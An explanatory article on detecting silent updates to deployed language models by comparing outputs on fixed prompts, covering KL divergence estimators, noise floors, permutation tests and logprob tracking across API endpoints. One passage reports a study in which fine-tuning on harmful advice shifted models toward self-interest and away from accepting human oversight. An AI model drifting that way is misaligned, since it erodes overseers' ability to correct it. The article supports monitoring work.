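# Measuring output divergence on fixed prompts to detect language model updates

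## Background: comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts

Output divergence testing checks whether a language model has changed. A tester sends a fixed set of prompts, called the reference prompt set, to an old and a new version of the model and measures how much the responses differ. This matters for AI safety because developers, customers and regulators rely on evaluations of one particular version, such as tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests or deceives its users. Those results may no longer apply after an update. Repeating the full evaluations every time is expensive. Comparing responses to fixed prompts costs far less, and testers can use it to decide when to repeat the safety evaluations.

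### How a model produces a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. If only three tokens exist, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the most likely token's probability rises to about 87%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation until the response ends.

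The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually add log probabilities (logprobs) instead. The leading token in the example has a logprob of ln 0.67, or about −0.4.

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to every possible response to a prompt. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count two model services as equivalent only if these distributions agree for all prompts. Testers cannot check this directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token responses to a single prompt. Instead, they choose some prompts and estimate the distributions for those prompts from sampled responses.

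### What counts as an update

An update is any change that alters what a deployed model outputs. The obvious case is a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) after further training or fine-tuning. Other examples are quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, and pruning, which removes some of the weights. An operator can also update a model without changing the weights by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on the platform X. Changing the serving software, the numerical routines (kernels) that run on the chips, or the chips themselves can also alter a model's outputs.

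Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, encountered the last group in August and September 2025. Users complained of worse answers, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints only to bugs in its serving infrastructure. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change began to increase the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began to give high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, and a few users who had asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Around the same time, a rewrite of the sampling code exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token at certain batch sizes.

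Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks did not detect the decline. According to the company, this was because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, the evaluations were noisy, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls also kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Because routing was "sticky", a user sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, so two people running the same check on the same day could have reached opposite conclusions. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

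Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons before answering, a caching bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt instruction that limited the length of its messages. Anthropic had tested that instruction internally for weeks and found no regression. When it later removed lines from the system prompt to isolate the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Both episodes concern the quality of answers rather than safety, but the same difficulty applies to safety evaluations because they also use a limited set of prompts and produce noisy scores.

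### The common procedure, and two questions it may answer

Published methods measure different things but follow the same basic steps. The tester fixes the prompts and settings and collects several responses per prompt from the old version. After a real or suspected update, the tester sends the same prompts again and computes either a score for each version or a distance between the two sets of responses. The tester then compares the result with the noise floor, which is the divergence between two runs of an unchanged model. Only a result above that floor is evidence of an update, and the tester must decide how large the excess has to be before acting.

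Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) automate the whole comparison in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Their system collects 800 responses of a few tokens each, typically every few hours, converts them to numerical vectors and compares them with a baseline. When the accumulated evidence of a change crosses a threshold, the system records a change event and makes the latest responses the new baseline. Resetting the baseline works well for monitoring reliability, but someone monitoring safety should also keep the responses of the version that went through the safety evaluations, because the evaluations describe that version.

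A tester may want to know whether anything has changed, or whether anything that matters for safety has changed, and the two questions require different measurements. To detect any change at all, the tester needs the most sensitive signal available, and a new habit of formatting lists counts as much as a new willingness to explain how to make a weapon. Leshin and colleagues connect the two questions when they warn that earlier safety validation may no longer apply after a silent change. Detecting a change removes the grounds for assuming that the old results hold, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse.

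The question about safety requires someone, or another model, to interpret the responses. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for small open models after fine-tuning them on harmful advice. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment, two dimensions (self-interest and acceptance of human oversight) shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. An average over a prompt set can therefore hide changes in the dimensions that matter. Kaplan also gives the example of a study in which the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. A reader cannot interpret that rise without knowing how much the rate would differ between two runs of the unchanged model. A report of "no change" is also hard to interpret unless it states how large a change the study could have missed.

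An early example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version no longer wrote out the steps that the prompt asked for and called almost every number composite, which yields about 50% accuracy because half of the numbers were prime. The share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped the code in formatting marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed these marks, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. The study also includes a noise floor for one task, an opinion survey. GPT-3.5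 changed 27% of its survey answers between versions, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% (March) and 7.0% (June).

### What the tester can see

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, sort methods by the access they need. White-box access means having the model's weights, as its developer does, or as anyone can by downloading an open model. With the weights of both versions, a tester can compute the exact probability each gives to any token of any text, without sampling. This can be done by feeding an existing response through the model in one pass, which often achieves three to five times the throughput of generating the response, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

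A tester with grey-box access cannot see the weights but receives some log probabilities along with the text. Chauvin et al. (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position.

Most customers and outside auditors have black-box access, meaning they see only the text a model produces. This makes updates harder to detect, because a response shows which tokens were sampled but not how probable they were. If an update lowers the probability of a refusal from 90% to 80%, a single response will usually look the same as before, so the tester has to send the prompt many times and count the refusals.

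### Why an unchanged model gives different outputs

Random sampling is the most familiar source of variation between responses to the same prompt. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, which should eliminate random sampling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 distinct responses when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

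The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its kernels add numbers depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. A user's logits therefore shift very slightly with other users' traffic. Where two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change which one is selected, and the texts then diverge. When Thinking Machines substituted kernels that keep the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fixed-order kernels were slower. On a smaller model, a test job took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 with the improved version of these kernels.

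Fixed-order kernels do not help when the hardware varies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) can alter responses significantly. The effect is largest in reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the long chain of reasoning that follows. In mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some of their parts, the output also depends on the rest of the batch, because other users' tokens compete for the same parts. Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from A100 and H200 GPUs to establish how much variation a tester should tolerate. For one mixture-of-experts model, the pooled range was so wide that a real change, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, was hard to distinguish from noise.

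A noise floor therefore applies only to the set-up in which it was measured. Two runs ten minutes apart on one machine will understate the ordinary variation between responses collected a month apart, and the tester will then mistake the effects of heavy server load for an update.

### Deciding whether a difference is real

A two-sample test is the standard tool for deciding whether two versions of a model respond differently. It starts from the null hypothesis that both sets of responses come from the same distribution, and estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Many methods in this field use a permutation test, which doesn't require a formula for how the difference varies by chance.

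In an invented example, each version gives four responses to one prompt. The old version's responses are 98, 99, 102 and 105 words long, and the new version's are 104, 109, 110 and 113. The means are 101 and 109, a difference of 8 words. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight lengths between them, four to each, were equally likely. Of these, 4 give a difference of at least 8 words in either direction, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. If the 104-word response had been 106 words long, only the observed division and the same division with the labels swapped would have given a difference as large as the one observed, for a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. With only eight responses, a change of two words in one of them can move the p-value across the customary limit of 0.05.

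Real tests have too many possible divisions to list, so the software draws a random sample. With several prompts, it shuffles the labels separately within each prompt and adds up the distances, as Leshin and colleagues do. Shuffling across prompts would mix differences between prompts with differences between versions.

The limit the tester picks is the false-positive rate, the share of unchanged models that the test will wrongly flag. A monitor that runs every hour at a limit of 0.05 raises more than one false alarm a day on average. A stricter limit reduces false alarms but also lowers the power, the probability that the test detects a real change. Power increases with the size of the change and the number of samples, and it can be low for a change that affects few requests. In its first weeks, Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If each request had been misrouted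 independently at that rate, a test of 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server.

With enough samples, a test will detect the rounding differences between two types of GPU and return a tiny p-value for a change that no user could notice. The p-value measures only the strength of the evidence that something differs, so the size of the difference has to be measured separately.

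To compare detection methods without choosing a cutoff score, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a real change scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison without one. If three unchanged comparisons score 1, 2 and 4 and three changed ones score 3, 5 and 6, the changed one scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Computing an AUC requires known changes, so Chauvin and colleagues altered five open models in 58 ways each, by fine-tuning, pruning and adding random noise. They ran 1,000 tests on each altered version and 1,000 on each original against itself. The resulting AUC applies only to the kinds of change tested, so a method that detects pruned weights well may still be poor at detecting a new system prompt.

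## KL divergence between two checkpoints

A tester who has the weights of both versions usually compares their output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the expected log ratio of the probabilities the two models give to responses drawn from one of them.

### One token

Take a single position in a response, where the old checkpoint gives token i the probability P(i) and the new one gives it Q(i). The KL divergence from P to Q is

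KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose a prompt allows just two first tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. The old checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new one 0.8 and 0.2. The two possible divergences are:

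KL(old‖new) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.1060 − 0.0693 = 0.037 nats

KL(new‖old) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.044 nats

These numbers can be read as a rate of evidence. If someone samples tokens from the old checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint it is, each token adds 0.037 nats on average to the log odds that it is the old one. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes about 3 nats, or roughly 82 tokens.

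### A whole response

Because token probabilities multiply, the log ratio for a whole response is a sum of log ratios, one for each position. Averaging over responses from P gives

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ Q(· | x, y₍<t₎) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y₍<t₎ is the text before position t, and E is the average over texts sampled from P. The calculation compares the two models' next-token distributions after the same preceding text at each position and sums the results. The end-of-response token counts as a position, so a change in response length also contributes to the total.

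To extend the example, suppose both checkpoints assign the same probabilities to whatever follows a refusal. After a compliant opening, two second tokens are possible. The old checkpoint gives them 0.5 each, and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at that second position is 0.511 nats, but the old checkpoint reaches it only a tenth of the time, so it adds 0.051. With the 0.037 from the first token, the total is 0.088 nats. In the other direction, the new checkpoint reaches the same position a fifth of the time, and the total is 0.118 nats. A large divergence at one position therefore adds little to the total if the model that supplies the text rarely reaches that position.

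### The two directions

KL(old‖new) is large when the new checkpoint has become unlikely to write what the old one often wrote, and KL(new‖old) is large when the new checkpoint writes things the old one almost never wrote. The second case is often the greater safety concern. For example, if an update raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales down everything else in proportion, KL(old‖new) is 0.010 nats and KL(new‖old) is 0.082. Making the response even rarer under the old checkpoint would increase KL(new‖old) without limit, but KL(old‖new) would stay at about 0.010, because it comes almost entirely from the other responses each becoming 1% less likely.

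The two directions also differ in what the developer must keep. For KL(old‖new), a developer can save the old checkpoint's responses and their log probabilities at the time of the safety evaluation, and later run only the new checkpoint. KL(new‖old) requires the old weights, because the old checkpoint has to score the new checkpoint's responses. A developer who deletes old checkpoints therefore cannot estimate KL(new‖old), which is more sensitive to new behaviour.

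Papers differ in what they call "forward" and "reverse" KL, and writing out the order of the two models avoids the confusion. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls KL(old‖new) the forward divergence, where "old" is the model before fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses "forward" for KL(target‖model), where the target is the distribution that training aims at and the model is the one being trained. Minimising KL(target‖model) makes the model spread out to cover everything the target does, whereas minimising KL(model‖target) makes it concentrate on some of what the target does. In a simulation with bell curves, minimising KL(target‖model) preserved slightly more of the old behaviour when the model had a single peak, and minimising KL(model‖target) preserved more when it had two.

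### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can add up the formula over every possible response, so testers estimate it:

1. Sample a response to each reference prompt from the first-named model, at temperature 1 and with no tokens excluded.
2. Feed the prompt and the response through both models and record the log probability that each gives to every token.
3. Subtract the second model's log probability from the first's at each position, and add up the differences.
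4. Average over responses and prompts.

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, applied this plain log-ratio estimator to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model after further training on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Sheikh sampled from the base model (the model before this training), with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and averaged the log-ratios over positions instead of adding them up. One version, trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, had a divergence of 0.111 nats per token, so a typical token of the base model's solutions had become about 10% less likely.

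Scoring the same text under both models has a large advantage over comparing two separate sets of samples. If the checkpoints are identical, the noise floor contains only rounding differences between runs, because every difference in step 3 is otherwise zero, whichever responses the tester drew. If the checkpoints differ, the plain estimator is noisy. In the one-token example, it returns +0.118 for a refusal and −0.693 for a compliant opening, with an average of 0.037 and a standard deviation of 0.243. About a quarter of all ten-sample batches would give a negative estimate, even though KL divergence cannot be negative. A tester would need about 4,400 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value.

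A simple correction reduces the noise. Let r be the second model's probability for the sampled token divided by the first's. The plain estimator is −ln r, and the corrected one is

(r − 1) − ln r

Because r − 1 averages zero over samples from the first model, adding it to each sample's value leaves the expected result unchanged. The corrected value is never negative. In the example it is 0.007 for a refusal and 0.307 for a compliant opening, with a standard deviation of 0.090, so about 600 samples give the precision that previously required 4,400. The correction has to be made token by token, because r for a whole response is a product of many ratios and can become very large. With 100 independent positions like the one in the example, the true divergence is 3.7 nats and the plain estimator's standard deviation is 2.4, but correcting with the whole-response ratio would raise that standard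 deviation to nearly 200.

Rao-Blackwellization goes further by replacing a random quantity with its average, given what is already known. The statistical theorem behind the name guarantees that this keeps the expected value and cannot increase the variance. A forward pass yields probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so the tester can compute the exact divergence at each position and add up the results, using the sampled response only to supply the preceding text. In the one-token example, every sample then gives exactly 0.037. In the two-token example, the standard deviation falls from 0.36 to 0.15, and the remaining variation comes from which opening the model samples. The theorem's guarantee applies to each position separately. The variance of the sum usually falls too, but not always, because the plain estimator's errors at different positions sometimes cancel. The method needs no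 extra passes through the models, but it does need the full distribution at every position, which in practice means having the weights.

### Settings that distort the number

Many deployed models use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a limit p, discards the rest, and rescales what is left. If the kept tokens have total probability c, rescaling raises each of their log probabilities by −ln c. With p set to 0.95, c is at least 0.95, so the shift is at most 0.051 nats per token, which is more than the divergence in the one-token example. A tester who compares rescaled log probabilities from one system with unscaled ones from another could find this much divergence between two copies of the same checkpoint.

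Truncation also biases the sample. With p set to 0.85, the old checkpoint in the example would always refuse, because the refusal token alone exceeds the limit. Every sample would then give +0.118, and the tester would report three times the true divergence between the checkpoints. But users' outputs also come from the truncated distribution. Under the same limit the new checkpoint keeps both tokens, so users would see refusals fall from 100% to 80%, and KL(new‖old) between the deployed systems would be infinite. A tester has to choose whether to measure the change in the weights, by sampling without truncation, or the change in the product, by sampling with the deployed settings, and then sample both versions the same way.

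With grey-box access, the API returns log probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Summing the KL formula over those tokens alone does not give a KL divergence and can produce a negative number. A sounder method groups all the missing tokens into a single "other" category, which takes the remaining probability. Merging outcomes never raises a KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound, and it misses changes among the unlisted tokens. The two versions' lists may also contain different tokens. Such an API often gives log probabilities only for text it has just generated, not for text the tester supplies. The two versions' responses soon differ, and from then on their distributions follow different preceding text. The first position avoids this problem, which makes single-token tests attractive.

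If an update replaces the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the token positions in the two models' responses no longer correspond. For example, the old tokenizer may treat "unhappy" as one token and the new one may split it into "un" and "happy". Both checkpoints still assign a probability to the complete string, so the tester can compare whole responses. The comparison is approximate because a string can usually be split in several ways, and its true probability is the sum over all of them. Averages remain comparable per character but not per token.

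Even with one tokenizer, the result depends on how the divergence is averaged. For example, if one prompt leads to a 10-token refusal with 2 nats of divergence and another leads to a 1,000-token essay with 10 nats, the average per response is 6 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 12/1,010, or 0.012 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token rates gives 0.105. Pooling gives the refusal's rate almost no weight, and refusals are often the shortest responses in a safety test. A per-token figure is therefore hard to use without the averaging method and the response lengths.

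### How far a score can move

A KL divergence has no obvious meaning for a user, but it limits how much any expected score can change. Let f be a score between 0 and 1 for a response, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The change in its expected value is Σ f(y) [P(y) − Q(y)]. This is greatest when f is 1 wherever P is larger than Q and 0 elsewhere, so no expected score can change by more than the total variation distance (TV), which is the total probability that shifts from some responses to others.

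Pinsker's inequality connects TV to KL, and the proof is short. Merge all responses into two groups, those that P makes more likely than Q does and all the others. Let a be the first group's probability under P and b its probability under Q, so that TV = a − b. Merging cannot raise the KL divergence, so it is enough to prove that the divergence between the two-group distributions is at least 2(a − b)². Hold a fixed and consider the divergence minus 2(a − b)². Its slope in b is

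(b − a) [1 / (b(1 − b)) − 4]

Because b(1 − b) is never more than 1/4, the bracket is never negative. The expression therefore falls until b reaches a, where it equals zero, and rises afterwards. It is never below zero, which gives

change in score ≤ TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

For the one-token example, the bound is √(0.0367/2) = 0.135. The refusal rate moved by 0.1, so the bound is fairly tight here. The bound holds for KL in either direction, so a tester who has both values can use the smaller. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the bound as √(2·KL), which is twice as large, in *TMS*, a paper on fine-tuning without forgetting. With KL(new‖old), their version gives 0.30 for the example and the tighter form gives 0.15.

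The bound covers every score of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet, which is its main attraction for safety. It also applies to averages, so the mean change over a set of prompts is at most the square root of half the mean divergence. But it holds only for the prompts on which the tester measured the divergence, and a low mean can hide a large change on a few of them. It also requires the true divergence, and the tester has only an estimate.

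For responses of ordinary length, the bound is usually too weak to help. It exceeds 1, and so excludes nothing, once the divergence passes 2 nats per response. At the 0.111 nats per token that Sheikh measured, that takes about 18 tokens. Guaranteeing that no score moves by more than one percentage point requires a divergence below 0.0002 nats for the entire response, and fine-tuned models in published studies diverge far more than that. For any realistic update, then, only experiments can show whether KL is informative about behaviour.

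### Whether KL predicts a change in behaviour

Most of the evidence comes from research on forgetting, the loss of existing abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings using each of two methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates supplied answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it generates its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their scores on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much of theirs.

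To find out what determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues moved to a problem small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones in images and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. Across roughly 500 runs per method, KL(old‖new) on the digit task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The reverse direction reached 0.93 and total variation 0.80, while measures of change in the weights or internal activations stayed below 0.6.

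Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated the divergence directly. They calculated which labelling with perfect accuracy was closest in KL to the original network, and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the ones trained with RL. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the training method stayed the same and only the target changed. However, the ranking of predictors comes entirely from the small network, where the two directions of KL were close. For the language models the R² was 0.71, and they attribute this weaker fit to noise in the estimates. They have no explanation for why a shift on one task should damage another, and they leave open whether the relation holds for the largest models.

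In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues tested the relation on other tasks and found it weaker. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), and measured the average drop in performance on the remaining tasks, which included two safety datasets. The table gives their results for the two smallest models. Each cell shows KL(old‖new), estimated from 100 examples, followed by the drop in percentage points. "Self-SFT" means training on the model's own correct answers, and "SFT" means training on a larger model's answers.

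| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

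The correlation between divergence and drop is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. RL has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two kinds of supervised training, the model with the larger divergence forgot less in four rows out of six. Absolute values are even less informative. One model lost 14 points with a divergence of 3.0, while another gained slightly with a divergence of 70.6. Response length may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the figures are per token or per response, but values in the hundreds are plausible only as totals over long responses, and such totals are not comparable between tasks.

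Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report the least favourable results in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They used several variants of fine-tuning to train models on new documents, which were either invented news stories or biomedical texts. For two models, they correlated the per-token divergence on the training data with the loss in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive on the news stories, from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four were negative on the biomedical texts, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation rests on only six data points, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge, and would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. None of the eight does, so the experiment does not confirm the relation but is only weak evidence against it.

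Another result in the same paper is a bigger problem for relying on a single score. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 80.7 to 65.8 on instruction following and from 49.9 to 24.5 on mathematics, but lost less than two points on each of two reasoning and science benchmarks. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the abilities that declined most were generally those added by training after pretraining. Developers also teach models to refuse during that later training, so refusals may be similarly exposed, although the study did not test them. One divergence value covered all of these changes, so a tester could not have used it to identify which abilities to check.

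Khan and colleagues report that forgetting rises steadily with divergence from the original model, across SFT, RL and their own method. They explain this with the inequality above. However, the inequality requires the divergence and the scores to come from the same prompts, and they measured divergence on prompts from the new task and forgetting on other benchmarks. Their plot therefore supports the empirical relation, but the relation it shows does not follow from the inequality. The amount of forgetting also varies by benchmark. After SFT, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 24.6 points on a science test and 3.7 on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions.

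Sheikh's experiment shows more clearly that the size of a divergence does not determine its consequences. The model that had seen the same solutions eight times solved 95.4% of held-out problems, against 94.7% for the base model, despite a divergence of 0.111 nats per token. Most of the divergence (63%) arose at positions where both models ranked the same token first and the trained model gave it a higher probability. At temperature 0, such a change would not alter the chosen token. Further training on unrelated instructions then reduced the model's accuracy to 86.0%, or to 59.3% at three times the learning rate. Sheikh also built a model with three-quarters as much divergence but without repeated texts, and further training at the higher learning rate did not harm it. The fragile model's divergence was high before its accuracy fell, but a robust model could have a similar value.

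Shenfeld, Padmanabhan, Khan and their colleagues all measured KL on prompts or texts from the task the model had just learned, where an update has the most direct effect. A developer can do the same, but a customer or auditor rarely knows what the new training data contained. If their reference prompts happen to be very different from that data, they may measure a small divergence even when the model has lost abilities elsewhere.

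## Detecting any change from the first output token

A customer can detect an update without knowing what it was trained on. Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization usually alter weights throughout a model, which slightly shifts its output probabilities on almost every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the new training data. Chauvin and colleagues built two monitoring methods on this observation. Both request a single token of output, which makes them cheap enough to run every hour.

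### Logprob tracking

Logprob tracking works with APIs that return log probabilities:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Repeat the request, ten times in the main experiments, and average each token's log probability.
3. Do the same after a suspected update.
4. For every token that appears in either set, take the absolute difference between its two averages. The score is the mean of these differences.
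5. Run a permutation test, shuffling the requests between the two sets.

When a token near the bottom of the list is missing from a response, the method assigns it the lowest log probability in that response, because its true value cannot be higher.

In an invented example, two tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 before the update and −0.54 and −1.10 after it. The absolute differences are 0.04 and 0.10, and the score is their average, 0.07. Shuffling will almost never produce a score that large if each value varies by about 0.01 between identical requests, but it often will if each value varies by 0.3, in which case the tester has no evidence of an update.

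Random sampling does not affect the log probabilities, because the API reports them directly. The remaining variation is rounding noise caused by other users' traffic. Over two weeks in August 2025, the log probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for "x" fluctuated around steady averages. Checking for exact equality would therefore have raised constant false alarms, but comparing averages avoids them.

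### How small a change it can detect

Chauvin and colleagues computed AUCs on a benchmark called TinyChange, which contains 58 altered versions of each model. Ten versions come from ordinary fine-tuning on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 examples, with one training step per example. Ten more come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Another 22 come from pruning between 0.1% and 100% of the weights, either the smallest ones or a random selection, and the last 16 come from adding random noise of increasing size. To make the fine-tuning changes hard to detect, Chauvin and colleagues used real conversations with GPT-4 as examples, because they resemble what these models already write. They also processed the test prompts in batches with random user requests to imitate a busy server.

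They compared logprob tracking with two other methods. One measures accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, a string-kernel test, compares the text of 50-token responses to 25 prompts.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| String-kernel test | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

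The first two intervals overlap, so logprob tracking may not be much more accurate than the algebra questions overall, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt per hour. Since a test compares ten earlier responses with ten new ones, a tester who spends $0.14 a year has to wait ten hours for the new ones. Sending all ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

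The advantage is clearer for small changes. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning had removed only one weight in 1,024, the smallest amount in the benchmark. The algebra questions reached that AUC only when one weight in 16 was removed, and the string-kernel test only when half were. The prompt hardly mattered. Across 16 prompts averaging 1.5 to 33 tokens, the AUC differed by about one percentage point between the shortest and the longest.

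LoRA updates were harder to detect for all three methods, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to the updates' smaller size. On the smallest Qwen model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step. After 256 steps, the ratio was still 250. LoRA limits the change in each weight matrix to a low rank, here 8, so the change can combine only eight independent patterns. The best rank-8 approximation of a full update is smaller than the update itself because it keeps only the eight largest components.

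This argument explains only part of the gap. The weight matrices in that model have at most about 900 components, and the eight largest must account for at least 8/900 of the sum of squares, so dropping the rest can shrink an update by a factor of 11 at most. Other features of the set-up must explain the remainder. One is probably that these LoRA updates changed only the attention layers. A LoRA update that escapes detection is not necessarily harmless. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the distance the weights moved was a poor predictor of forgetting.

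### Suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) across 10 providers, collecting more than 1.7 million responses over more than four months. Because they had no independent record of real updates, they used a strict rule for flagging changes. Each hour, they calculated the score between two adjacent windows of 24 responses, and they flagged a change only if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's running mean.

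The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

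These counts cover only large shifts. A score of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, far more than the smallest changes the method detected on TinyChange. None of the four providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

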